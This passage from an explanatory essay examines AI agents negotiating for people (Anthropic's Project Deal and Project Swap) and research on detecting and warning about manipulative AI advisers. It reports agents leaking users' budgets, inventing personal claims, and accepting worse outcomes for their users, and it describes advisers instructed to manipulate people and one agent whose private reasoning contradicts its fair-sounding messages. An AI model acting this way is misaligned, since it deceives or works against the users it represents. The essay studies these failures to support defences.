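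Some agents made the opposite mistake and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 allowed rounds ran out. This was most common with weak models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The seller in these cases may have been honest about its limit.

When a buyer's agent pays more than the retail price, it shares responsibility with the seller. With budgets above that price, every buying model except the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 sometimes overpaid in this way. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, the buyer's agent disclosed it, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. The seller took advantage of the answer, but the buyer's agent had instructions to protect the budget and could see the retail price throughout. A screening agent could have prevented the loss by withholding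 the budget or comparing the final price with the retail price, without having to decide whether the seller's question was manipulative.

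## Project Deal and Project Swap: AI agents trading real goods for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings that real people wanted to sell, and those people then rated the results. The chairs in the MIT competition had no owners who could say whether they were happy with the price.

### How Project Deal worked

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack. Users couldn't step in or approve deals, an arrangement Anthropic says it wouldn't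 recommend in the real world.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents agreed to 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants didn't know which run was real or how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey about all four.

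Anthropic assigned the models at random because people who choose a better agent usually differ in other ways too. Someone who pays for the best model may also own nicer things or write more careful instructions, so a high price for their bicycle would be weak evidence that the model negotiated well. In Project Deal, the owner of a nice bicycle was as likely to get Haiku as anyone else. Some participants had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, with the same goods and instructions, so Anthropic could also compare each person's results under the two models. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a later study of trading by AI agents, also collects inputs once and replays them in every version of a market, so that differences between versions can't be due to new answers.

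### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was selling it than when Haiku was, and it cost $2.45 less when Opus was buying. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect was about an eighth of the mean price.

These estimates assume that the seller's and buyer's effects add up. The table shows the implied price of one item, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents.

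| | Haiku buying | Opus buying |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku selling | Baseline | −$2.45 |
| Opus selling | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

When both sides have the stronger model, the price is almost the same as when neither does. On price alone, a user who upgrades gains mainly at the expense of someone who hasn't. But Opus users also each completed about two more deals than Haiku users, and an extra deal can benefit both sides.

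Some individual gaps were large. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35 in another run. Opus had asked for $60 and several agents bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Opus also sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Participants were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that took place weren't random. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate the model's effect. An agent that finds a keener buyer still gets its owner more money, but it may not have bargained any better.

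The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The table implies a gap of only $2.45 because it compares prices for the same items. The raw averages also reflect differences in what the two kinds of buyer bought.

### Losses that users didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where each end meant the deal cheated one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on another seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

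Anthropic also showed participants everything their agent had bought and sold in each run and asked them to rank the four results. Of the 28 people represented by Haiku in one mixed run and by Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

This comparison should have made losses easier to notice than in ordinary life. A user normally sees only one outcome, so the owner of the ruby would know about the $35 but not the $65. The participants could see both outcomes, and more than a third of the 28 still preferred what the weaker model got them.

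Some of them may have had good reasons, since they were ranking whole bundles. A person might prefer the run where they paid $3 too much for a lamp but also got a book they had wanted for years. The sample is also small, so a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with anything from about 40% to nearly 80% of people preferring the Opus result.

The fairness averages could also hide losses if participants read one end of the scale as "unfair to the buyer" and the other as "unfair to the seller". The ratings of a Haiku user who paid too much for one item and charged too little for another would then average out near the middle.

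Even with these doubts, a user's satisfaction can't show whether their agent was out-negotiated. Haiku users got worse prices than Opus users but rated their deals about as highly. A company that judged its shopping agent by customer ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two models. It might have concluded that both served users well, since 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

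Comparing the price with an outside benchmark would be a better check, but a broken folding bike has no list price. Losses like these are probably hardest to notice with second-hand goods, because someone buying a new television can look up what other shops charge.

### "A fellow Claude"

One participant, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy itself a present. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that its human had allowed it one gift for itself under $5. The seller's agent, also a Claude model, expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". The deal went through, and Anthropic keeps the balls in its office.

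Mikaela's agent had disclosed its spending limit in its opening message, and in the published exchange the seller's agent didn't try to use it. When Rowan's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on the folding bike, the seller's Opus agent asked for $75 and accepted $65. In Liu's worst-case test, by contrast, a seller that learned a buyer's limit charged exactly that amount.

The sellers may have lost a little money by being so relaxed. That matters little for two dollars' worth of ping-pong balls, but a user selling a car might object if their agent went easy on the buyer's agent because both ran on the same model. One cheerful exchange isn't enough evidence to tell whether that happened here, or how serious the risk is when one model serves both sides.

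Some agents also made false statements that nobody had asked for. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human chatting online. The claim did not appear to affect the arrangement, and the people and the dog met.

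A screening agent that flagged every false statement would have warned its user about a harmless outing. It would probably also have flagged Rowan's cowboy, which claimed to be poor and to have holes in its boots. An invented hardship could be manipulative if the seller believed it, but these sellers could presumably tell it was a joke.

The setting partly explains the friendly atmosphere. The participants were volunteers and colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and one asked for a gentle negotiator because he didn't want a reputation as "a haggler". Every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

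Project Deal measured what users can lose to a better bargainer when no seller is hostile. A deceptive seller might hide buyers' losses even more effectively, but might also deliver something so bad that the buyer noticed at once. The finding about unnoticed losses may therefore not apply to every kind of cheating.

### Project Swap and what agents know about their users

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, is a more controlled sequel in which employees brought a book they wanted to give away. Colliander reports 201 participants in six offices. Each chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and then an agent pitched and haggled with other agents on an open trading floor to find them a summer read.

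The participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic test how well each agent understood its user. For each of the 45 possible pairs of books, Anthropic could check whether the agent and its user preferred the same one. They agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent choosing between two of the books for its user would still have picked the wrong one about four times in ten.

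Suppose a user mentions enjoying a long novel about Tudor England, and the agent concludes that they like long novels when they actually like the Tudor setting. The agent might bargain well and still come back with a long novel about whaling. A screening agent that had read only the same chat would find nothing wrong with the trade.

Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their users. The same problem occurred in Project Deal, where an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The seller hadn't misled the agent, which just didn't know that its user had that snowboard.

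A longer interview would probably help, but it would also give the agent more information about its user that it could reveal to a seller.

### Tough and cooperative instructions

Project Deal's participants chose how their agents would bargain, and one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from aggressive sellers went for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also didn't significantly change how often items sold or what buyers paid.

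This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Opus and Haiku, because Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, and the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4 in either direction. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as having Opus did without Anthropic detecting it. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

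Project Swap tested instructions more directly. Colliander reports that Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better, but only by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus produced a gain of about 0.12, six times as large.

The cooperative agents' instructions did change their behaviour. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some of them knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. An agent with those instructions can leave its user worse off even if no other agent pressures it, and the user may not want to be that generous.

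Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two experiments' results may differ because toughness helps only a little and Project Deal had too little data to show it.

The experiments also measured different things. In a sale, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But two people who swap books can both end up with one they prefer, so a ruthless agent has less to gain. In the MIT competition, where an agent could lose a deal by being unpleasant, warm agents did better overall.

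Telling an agent to be tough therefore looks like weaker protection than giving it a better model. According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who have never been able to pay for a representative. But she said gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

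### Anthropic's work on negotiating norms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's summary of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. The work covers haggling over prices, disputes with customer service and negotiations over pay. 凤凰网's summary describes an effort to develop "negotiating norms" for agents dealing with other agents whose goals conflict with theirs. The accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, and the company declined to comment.

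Anthropic is reportedly weighing how wary an agent should be of its counterpart. The agents in Project Deal would have gained very little from suspicion, since nobody was trying to cheat them. Demanding proof that there were really 19 ping-pong balls, for example, would mostly have annoyed the user's colleagues.

In an open market, the same trust could cost users money. How suspicious an agent should be depends on how common dishonest counterparts are, which it doesn't know when it enters an unfamiliar market. It could partly avoid this problem by being strict about a few things with everyone, such as never disclosing its user's spending limit, and relaxed about the rest.

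Another issue is how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Project Deal's agents never did, and asking once would have prevented the duplicate snowboard. But if Haiku had asked the ruby's owner to approve a sale at $35, the owner might well have said yes, because the owner couldn't have told from the offer that another agent could get $65.

Consulting the user helps most when they know something the agent doesn't, such as what they already own or whether they mind sharing an address. It helps much less when neither the user nor the agent knows what the other side would pay. Every question also takes up some of the time the user hoped to save by having an agent.

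Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The document could specify what the agent may spend and disclose, and when it must stop and ask the user. Such a document would have prevented the $35 ruby sale only if the owner had known to set a higher minimum price.

According to Colliander, the Project Swap report notes that American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need a similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

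Project Swap's ranking exercise is a simple version of that test. A user could rank ten products before letting an agent spend any money, and take back control if the agent's ranking looked nothing like theirs.

A duty to seek the best price would deal more directly with losses that users don't notice, because it wouldn't rely on the user to complain. It would be easier to enforce for shares than for a broken folding bike, since a regulator can look up a share's market price at the time of sale.

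## What manipulation detectors can tell about a speaker's intent

Nobody in Anthropic's two markets set out to cheat, but some sellers in an open market will, and a screening agent would need a way to identify them. Researchers have built detectors that read a conversation and judge whether one speaker is manipulating the other. Testing a detector requires conversations for which the right answer is already known. To establish that answer, researchers have asked onlookers, instructed an AI to manipulate someone, or measured whether the listener's beliefs changed.

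### What onlookers call manipulation

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first manipulation datasets, contains 4,000 dialogues between pairs of film characters. Three students from a group of 17 judged each dialogue. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues and split on the other 1,085, more than a quarter.

Detectors struggled even with the dialogues on which the students agreed. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, classified 66% of them correctly. Since about 69% of these dialogues were manipulative, a program that answered "manipulative" every time would have done slightly better. Meta's Llama-2-13B came close to doing that, flagging 879 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered not manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, and the researchers noticed that it tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. Training Llama on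 part of the dataset raised its accuracy to 77%.

These models are long out of date, and film characters probably manipulate people more openly than a hotel's booking agent would. Two later datasets use more natural speech, but still only between people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) takes its conversations from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) has 5,000 dialogues from web videos.

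Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, studied a situation closer to that of a user facing a sales agent. They had three AI models write conversations in which a chatbot advises someone about a purchase, a career decision or a political question. They told the chatbot to use a specific manipulative tactic, only to be persuasive, or to be helpful. Seven paid annotators rated 553 of the conversations and saw manipulation in 84% of those with a prescribed tactic, 75% of those where the chatbot was told only to be persuasive, and 10% of those where it was told to be helpful. So a shop owner who asks for a persuasive sales agent may well get a manipulative one without meaning to.

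The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot was manipulative at all. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. They agreed much less on which tactic it was using, with an alpha of 0.59 for peer pressure but only 0.17 for "negging", which means making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply in order to feel better. Two careful readers are more likely to disagree about a warning that names the tactic than about a vague one, though the specific warning may sound more authoritative.

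Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best detector overall, caught 96% of the conversations that annotators considered manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. Most of the conversations were manipulative, which makes these figures less impressive. When Gemini named a specific tactic, it was right about 55% of the time on average. A much smaller model that Contro and colleagues trained did almost as well across all the categories, which could matter for privacy because a small model could run on the user's own phone. They nevertheless judged that no detector they tested was ready for real use, because monitoring many conversations would probably produce too many false positives relative to correct detections.

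### Detecting an instruction to mislead

Onlookers can misjudge a speaker's intent. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) avoided this problem in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* by assigning the intentions themselves. They told about a fifth of their AI assistants to steer simulated users towards decisions that contradicted the users' own goals, and the rest to help. A detector then summarised each speaker's apparent intent and used the summary to judge whether the assistant was manipulative.

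The researchers ran the same detector on eight kinds of decision, from choosing lunch to investing savings. They first asked it for a yes or no, then for a score from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 2. The table gives the share of malicious assistants each method caught and the share of honest assistants the score wrongly flagged.

| Decision | Caught, yes or no | Caught, score | Honest assistants flagged, score |
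|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 52% | 83% | 1.0% |
| Ethical dilemma | 33% | 85% | 7.4% |
| Technology and privacy | 29% | 74% | 0% |
| Travel | 24% | 84% | 0.6% |
| Routine choices | 21% | 86% | 0.7% |
| Social relationships | 19% | 81% | 2.3% |
| Major life decisions | 18% | 70% | 1.8% |
| Career | 18% | 76% | 2.0% |

The yes-or-no detector raised only 15 false alarms in 6,520 cases, but it missed nearly three quarters of the malicious assistants. It did best on financial decisions, perhaps because misleading claims about investments are relatively easy to recognise. Using the score caught far more malicious assistants, but the right cut-off seems to depend on the subject, since the one that produced no false alarms about privacy produced 60 about ethical dilemmas. An honest adviser has good reason to mention that reporting misconduct could lead to someone losing their job, which may look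 like an attempt to frighten them.

Detection therefore carries over only partly from one kind of decision to another, and these results probably overstate how well it does. Pi and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on these same conversations. They also didn't run the harder test of training a detector on some kinds of decision and testing it on the rest.

In the same study, assistants that planned their approach in advance received lower manipulation scores, yet simulated users accepted 15% of their recommendations, compared with 2% of the other assistants'. With one more round of conversation, the figures were 36% and 6%. Real people may respond differently, but it is worrying that the more persuasive assistants appeared less manipulative.

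### Detectors and changed minds

A user may not care whether a seller's agent fits a definition of manipulation if it doesn't influence them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether detectors can identify conversations that changed someone's mind. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by about 16 points on average, and a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

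The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and judging persuasion, including the one from MentalManip. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. That correlation was weak, at 0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The MentalManip score had a correlation of −0.02.

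The detectors may still have done their own task well, since a listener can ignore a clumsy attempt at manipulation or be persuaded by honest advice. The correlations also don't measure how well the detectors could pick out the conversations with a hidden incentive. But if what matters is how much the user is being swayed, a screening agent that used these scores to decide which messages most needed a warning would be choosing almost at random.

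Asking a model to predict the effect directly worked slightly better. GPT-4o predicted each participant's second rating from the conversation and their first rating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, so they often roughly indicated who would move and in which direction. But they were still off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 points for assuming that nobody would change their mind. The other three models tested did roughly as badly as that assumption.

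Shen and colleagues also had two trained annotators check a sample of 17 conversations. The annotators agreed closely on how far the AI had pursued its hidden incentive (alpha of 0.80) and less on how manipulative it was (0.61). They were checking whether the AI had followed its instructions, which is easier when those instructions are known. An agent screening messages for a traveller doesn't have the instructions a hotel gave its AI.

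### The same words from honest and dishonest sellers

Some messages contain no clue to the sender's honesty, even for a better detector. Suppose that of 100 people selling used bicycles, 80 are honest and 20 are dishonest. Thirty percent of the honest sellers have another interested buyer and mention it in their messages, and 30% of the dishonest sellers invent one. A shopper who reads that another buyer is interested could be dealing with any of 24 honest sellers or 6 dishonest ones. The odds that the seller is honest are 4 to 1, the same as before the message.

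The odds that a seller is honest after making a statement equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of honest sellers who make the statement divided by the share of dishonest sellers who do. Here both shares are 30%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If 60% of dishonest sellers made the statement, the ratio would be one half and the odds would fall to 2 to 1. The statement would then be a reason for suspicion, but two out of three sellers who made it would still be telling the truth.

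A detector can learn from examples how dishonest sellers' habits differ from honest sellers' habits, but a dishonest seller can remove the differences by copying honest sellers. The differences may also be small to start with. When Wang and colleagues used software to map film dialogues by meaning, the manipulative and innocent ones were thoroughly mixed together.

### When manipulation is rare

Even a detector that has found a real difference will raise mostly false alarms if few counterparts are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones would be much better than GPT-4 Turbo was on the film dialogues. If 5% of messages are manipulative, 1,000 messages include 50 manipulative ones and 950 honest ones. The detector would catch 45 of the manipulative messages and wrongly flag 95 of the honest ones, so 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%,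 would be correct.

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates. Two come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which measured how often companion apps used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye, for example by making the user feel guilty or afraid of missing out.

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Correct flags per 1,000 messages | False flags per 1,000 messages | Share of flags that are correct |
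|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 13.5% (the app Chai) | about 122 | about 87 | 58% |
| 59% (the app PolyBuzz) | 531 | 41 | 93% |

A sixth companion app, Flourish, produced no manipulative goodbyes, so every flag on it would be wrong. A screening agent could be more useful if it knew a seller's record, because it could take a flag more seriously when that record was bad.

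Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while building their dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to search a large collection of film dialogue, where manipulation is fairly rare, and checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only 464 (34%) were manipulative.

When few assistants are malicious, the share of flags that are correct depends more on false positives than on missed cases. If 5% of assistants were malicious, about 86% of the flags from Pi and colleagues' yes-or-no detector would be correct, compared with about 68% from their scoring method, because the yes-or-no detector rarely accused honest assistants. But it also missed most of the malicious ones, so someone about to invest their savings might prefer a detector that catches more of them and raises more false alarms. An unreliable warning can still be useful if it prompts someone to think again, and the warden that Wachowiak and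 colleagues tested helped people despite its mistakes.

### How much talk can convey when interests conflict

Even a screening agent that knew exactly what the counterpart wanted might not be able to learn much from what the counterpart said. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) for what later became known as cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without direct penalty and the listener can't check.

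Suppose a hotel's agent knows how much a traveller should spend on guided tours. The traveller knows only that the right amount is between $0 and $100, and considers every amount equally likely. The traveller wants to spend exactly the right amount, but the hotel earns a commission and would prefer $5 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what the traveller spends and what that side prefers. This is Crawford and Sobel's "uniform-quadratic" case, with a conflict of interest, *b*, of 0.05 when the $100 range is scaled to 1.

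The hotel can't credibly name an exact figure. If the traveller believed the figure, the hotel would inflate it by $5. A traveller who expected this would subtract $5, so the hotel would add more, and so on. But the hotel can credibly name a rough range, as long as lying about the range would leave it worse off than telling the truth.

For that to work, a hotel whose true figure falls exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between naming the lower range and the upper one. The traveller will spend the amount in the middle of whichever range the hotel names, so the hotel's preferred amount must be halfway between the two middles. If the lower range has width *v* and the upper one width *w*, that halfway point is (*w* − *v*)/4 above the border. The hotel's preferred amount is *b* above the border, so *w* = *v* + 4*b*, which means each range must be 4*b* wider than the one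 below it.

If there are *N* ranges and the narrowest has width *v*, their widths add up to *Nv* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *v* has to be greater than zero, *N* ranges are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the hotel can send at most three distinct messages. These are "under about $13", "about $13 to $47" and "over $47", and the traveller responds by spending about $7, $30 or $73. If the right amount is $40, the hotel would like the traveller to spend $45. The traveller will spend $30 if the hotel names the middle range and $73 if it names the top one. Since $30 is closer to $45, the hotel truthfully names the middle range.

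A smaller conflict allows more detail. If the hotel wanted only $1 more than the traveller, seven ranges would be possible. If it wanted at least $25 more, the traveller could learn nothing from any message and would do best to spend $50 whatever the hotel said.

The traveller in this example knows the hotel's motive perfectly and still can't get the exact figure, so a perfect detector of intent would not solve the problem. It would help the traveller judge how much to discount the hotel's advice, but it couldn't recover information that the hotel had a reason to leave out.

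The result assumes a single conversation with a hotel that calculates perfectly. Current AI agents don't calculate perfectly. Several of those in earlier sections revealed their users' budgets when silence would have paid better, so their messages can convey more than the theory allows. A hotel that wants repeat customers also has a reason to be more honest. A traveller who can look up tour prices doesn't have to rely on the hotel's word.

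### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the task

Detectors look for signs that someone is trying to influence the decision at hand. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied whether persuading an agent of something can change its work on an unrelated task, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They asked an agent for its opinion on a controversial topic, such as government regulation of online privacy, and gave it an argument for the opposite view. The agent then researched an unrelated subject on the web or wrote code. Other agents did the same tasks after a neutral conversation of the same length, or with no added conversation.

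Agents that had read the persuasive argument spent 56% longer on their web research and visited 16% more websites than those that had the neutral conversation. A screening agent would have had no obvious reason to block the argument, which didn't mention the research or give any instructions about it.

However, the effect looks much smaller in the comparison with no added conversation. The agents took 96 seconds on average after the persuasive argument, 61 after the neutral conversation and 83 with neither. They visited about 2.4 websites after the argument and 2.5 with no conversation. In the coding task, the persuaded agents worked at nearly the same speed as those that had no conversation, while the neutral conversation roughly doubled the time. The neutral conversation may therefore have changed the agents' behaviour more than the persuasive one did. The web results were also similar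 whether or not the agent had changed its stated opinion, so it is doubtful that being persuaded was the cause.

A second test gives clearer evidence that an unrelated opinion can affect how an agent does research. Jeong and colleagues left out the argument and told the agent, just before its research, that it believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents averaged 3.2 searches when told they believed the claim and 4.4 when told they disbelieved it. The first group also opened about 16% fewer pages. Agents given a neutral statement made about 4.3 searches.

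Both tests used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, and stronger models may be less affected. But if the effect carries over to shopping, an agent might compare fewer hotels because of something it read about privacy an hour earlier. The user would get a plausible recommendation and no sign that the search had been shorter than usual. Requiring the agent to compare at least five hotels would help, since it doesn't depend on identifying the message that shortened the search.

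### Checking claims instead of motives

A screening agent can avoid many of these difficulties by checking whether a statement is true instead of trying to work out why the seller made it. If the hotel's agent writes that only two rooms are left, the screening agent might find ten on another booking site, which it couldn't have learned by analysing the wording. The traveller can then ignore the claim without knowing whether the hotel lied or made an honest mistake.

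A detector can also look for specific acts, such as product recommendations that the user didn't ask for. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) used 630 simulated conversations to study how to detect these. The conversation usually shows whether the user asked for a recommendation, but not why the chatbot made it. A traveller's agent could label every unrequested upgrade as a sales offer without accusing the hotel of anything.

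People seem to agree more easily on narrow questions like this. In the study of companion apps, two raters sorted replies to users' goodbyes into a few defined types of manipulation, and their alpha was at least 0.91 for every app. Contro and colleagues' annotators judged whole conversations and reached only 0.61, although a short reply is also easier to judge than a long exchange.

Checking has limits too, because a true statement can still mislead and some claims can't be looked up. The shopper can't find out whether another person has asked about the bicycle, but they could test the claim by offering $70. A seller who has a buyer at $90 will refuse, while one who invented the buyer may well accept.

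### Reading offers instead of words

An offer can be better evidence than a statement because the person making it may have to honor it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides an example from 9,840 simulated negotiations between AI agents. In each one, a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost $30 to make and retailed for $60. The retailer's agent knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40, but the supplier's agent knew only that both were equally likely.

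A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to hide it, since the seller might charge more. It costs the buyer nothing to say that demand is low, but a small order to match that claim would sacrifice profit. Under the study's formulas, when demand is high, a contract for 80 units leaves about $2,160 of profit for the two sides to divide, while a contract for 40 leaves $1,200.

When the buyer moved first, those with high demand opened by asking for 77.8 units on average, while those with low demand asked for 41.6. A seller could usually have used that number to tell which kind of buyer it faced, without deciding whether to believe anything the buyer said. Some high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones. Liang and Xu had the agents' reasoning classified turn by turn and found this strategy in about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns, compared with 1% of low-demand buyers' turns.

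The agents' messages were a less reliable guide to their intent. The researchers found cases where an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning, which a screening agent would not see, was purely self-interested.

When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the effect on buyers depended on the model. The buyers' share of the profit rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, but profit shifted towards sellers with two of the Gemini models. So a user can't assume that limiting the seller to numbers will lead to a better deal.

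Offers also reveal information about the user. The buyer that opened with 78 units told the seller roughly how much it needed, just as the rising bids in the insurance example revealed Alice's budget. Cosentino and colleagues also found that an agent may not make good use of what it could infer. Liang and Xu's negotiations took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational players.

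A simpler check is whether accepting an offer would lose money. All the agents were instructed to refuse such deals, but the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that were unprofitable for one side in 19% of negotiations on average. For the strongest models, the rate was zero. In most of the unprofitable deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A short program that calculated the expected profit before each acceptance could have stopped these deals without reading any of the messages.

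## Two trials of warning users: LLM Wardens and DISARM

A detector that often makes mistakes could still protect people if its warnings led them to better decisions. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by having people talk to a manipulative AI and warning some of them. In LLM Wardens, from May, a second AI model watched the conversation and wrote the warnings, some of which were wrong. DISARM, from October, didn't need a detector because it took its warnings from the manipulative AI's own plans. LLM Wardens is therefore the better guide to what a product could do today, while DISARM is the better guide to what warnings could do if detection were reliable.

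### How the warden works

In each turn of the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, an AI adviser first sent the participant a message. The warden then read the whole conversation so far and either sent the participant a private note or sent nothing. Finally, the participant replied to the adviser, which did not receive the notes. A conversation lasted 9 to 11 turns, and in most scenarios the participant made a decision at the end.

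Each note gave a risk level, medium or high, and two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion. The warden's instructions were to send a note about things like false urgency, guilt, or pressure that grew after the participant resisted, and to send none if the request looked routine, the participant was coping well, or the warden had nothing new to add. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special training, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash used as the adviser.

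The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each of the 120 participants went through four scenarios, two with a hostile adviser that had a hidden goal and two with an honest one. Some participants had the warden in every conversation, and the others never had it.

| Scenario | The hostile adviser's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden | The warden's effect when the adviser was honest |
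|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Get the participant to choose a fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | Made some participants too cautious |
| File access | Get access to all the participant's personal files while building a website | 39 points | Participants offered narrower access |
| Board pitch | Get the participant to present a bold strategy that would probably pay less | 38 points | Participants chose the better strategy more often |
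| Hiring | Get the participant to hire the weaker of two candidates | 19 points | Warned too often about ordinary discussion |

Overall, participants made the decision the hostile adviser was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would probably have made that decision anyway, so the 65.4% figure probably overstates the adviser's influence. The 35-point drop isn't inflated in this way, because such participants should be about equally common in both groups.

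### Why the warden helped least with hiring

Without a warden, the hostile adviser was about as successful in the hiring scenario as in the others. Wachowiak and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in its success there to the warden, which was worse at warning participants about manipulation in that scenario.

The published notes suggest why. In the investment scenario, one note told a participant to stick to their calculation of each fund's expected value (its probability-weighted average payoff). In the file access scenario, another pointed out that a website project doesn't require access to every file in someone's home directory. A participant could confirm both points without judging the adviser's motives.

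Job candidates are harder to compare by calculation. One correct note in the hiring scenario flagged the adviser for "fear-mongering" and for not providing evidence. A mistaken note flagged an honest adviser for raising new doubts about a candidate just after the participant expressed a preference for them. But a good adviser would also raise doubts if the participant were about to hire the wrong person.

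The difference between the scenarios could also be partly due to chance. The 120 participants had 240 conversations with hostile advisers, or about 60 per scenario, and only about half of those had a warden. With so few conversations, the 19-point drop in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant, and the true effect might be close to that in the other scenarios.

### What the warden cost people with honest advisers

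When the adviser was honest, Wachowiak and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the participant made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The success rate in these conversations was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden than without one.

Some of these failures were less serious than others. In the file access scenario, the honest adviser had good reason to ask for access to a folder, and participants with a warden were less willing to grant it. They usually offered to upload a particular file or paste in the relevant text instead, which would have been enough for the task and kept the rest of the folder private.

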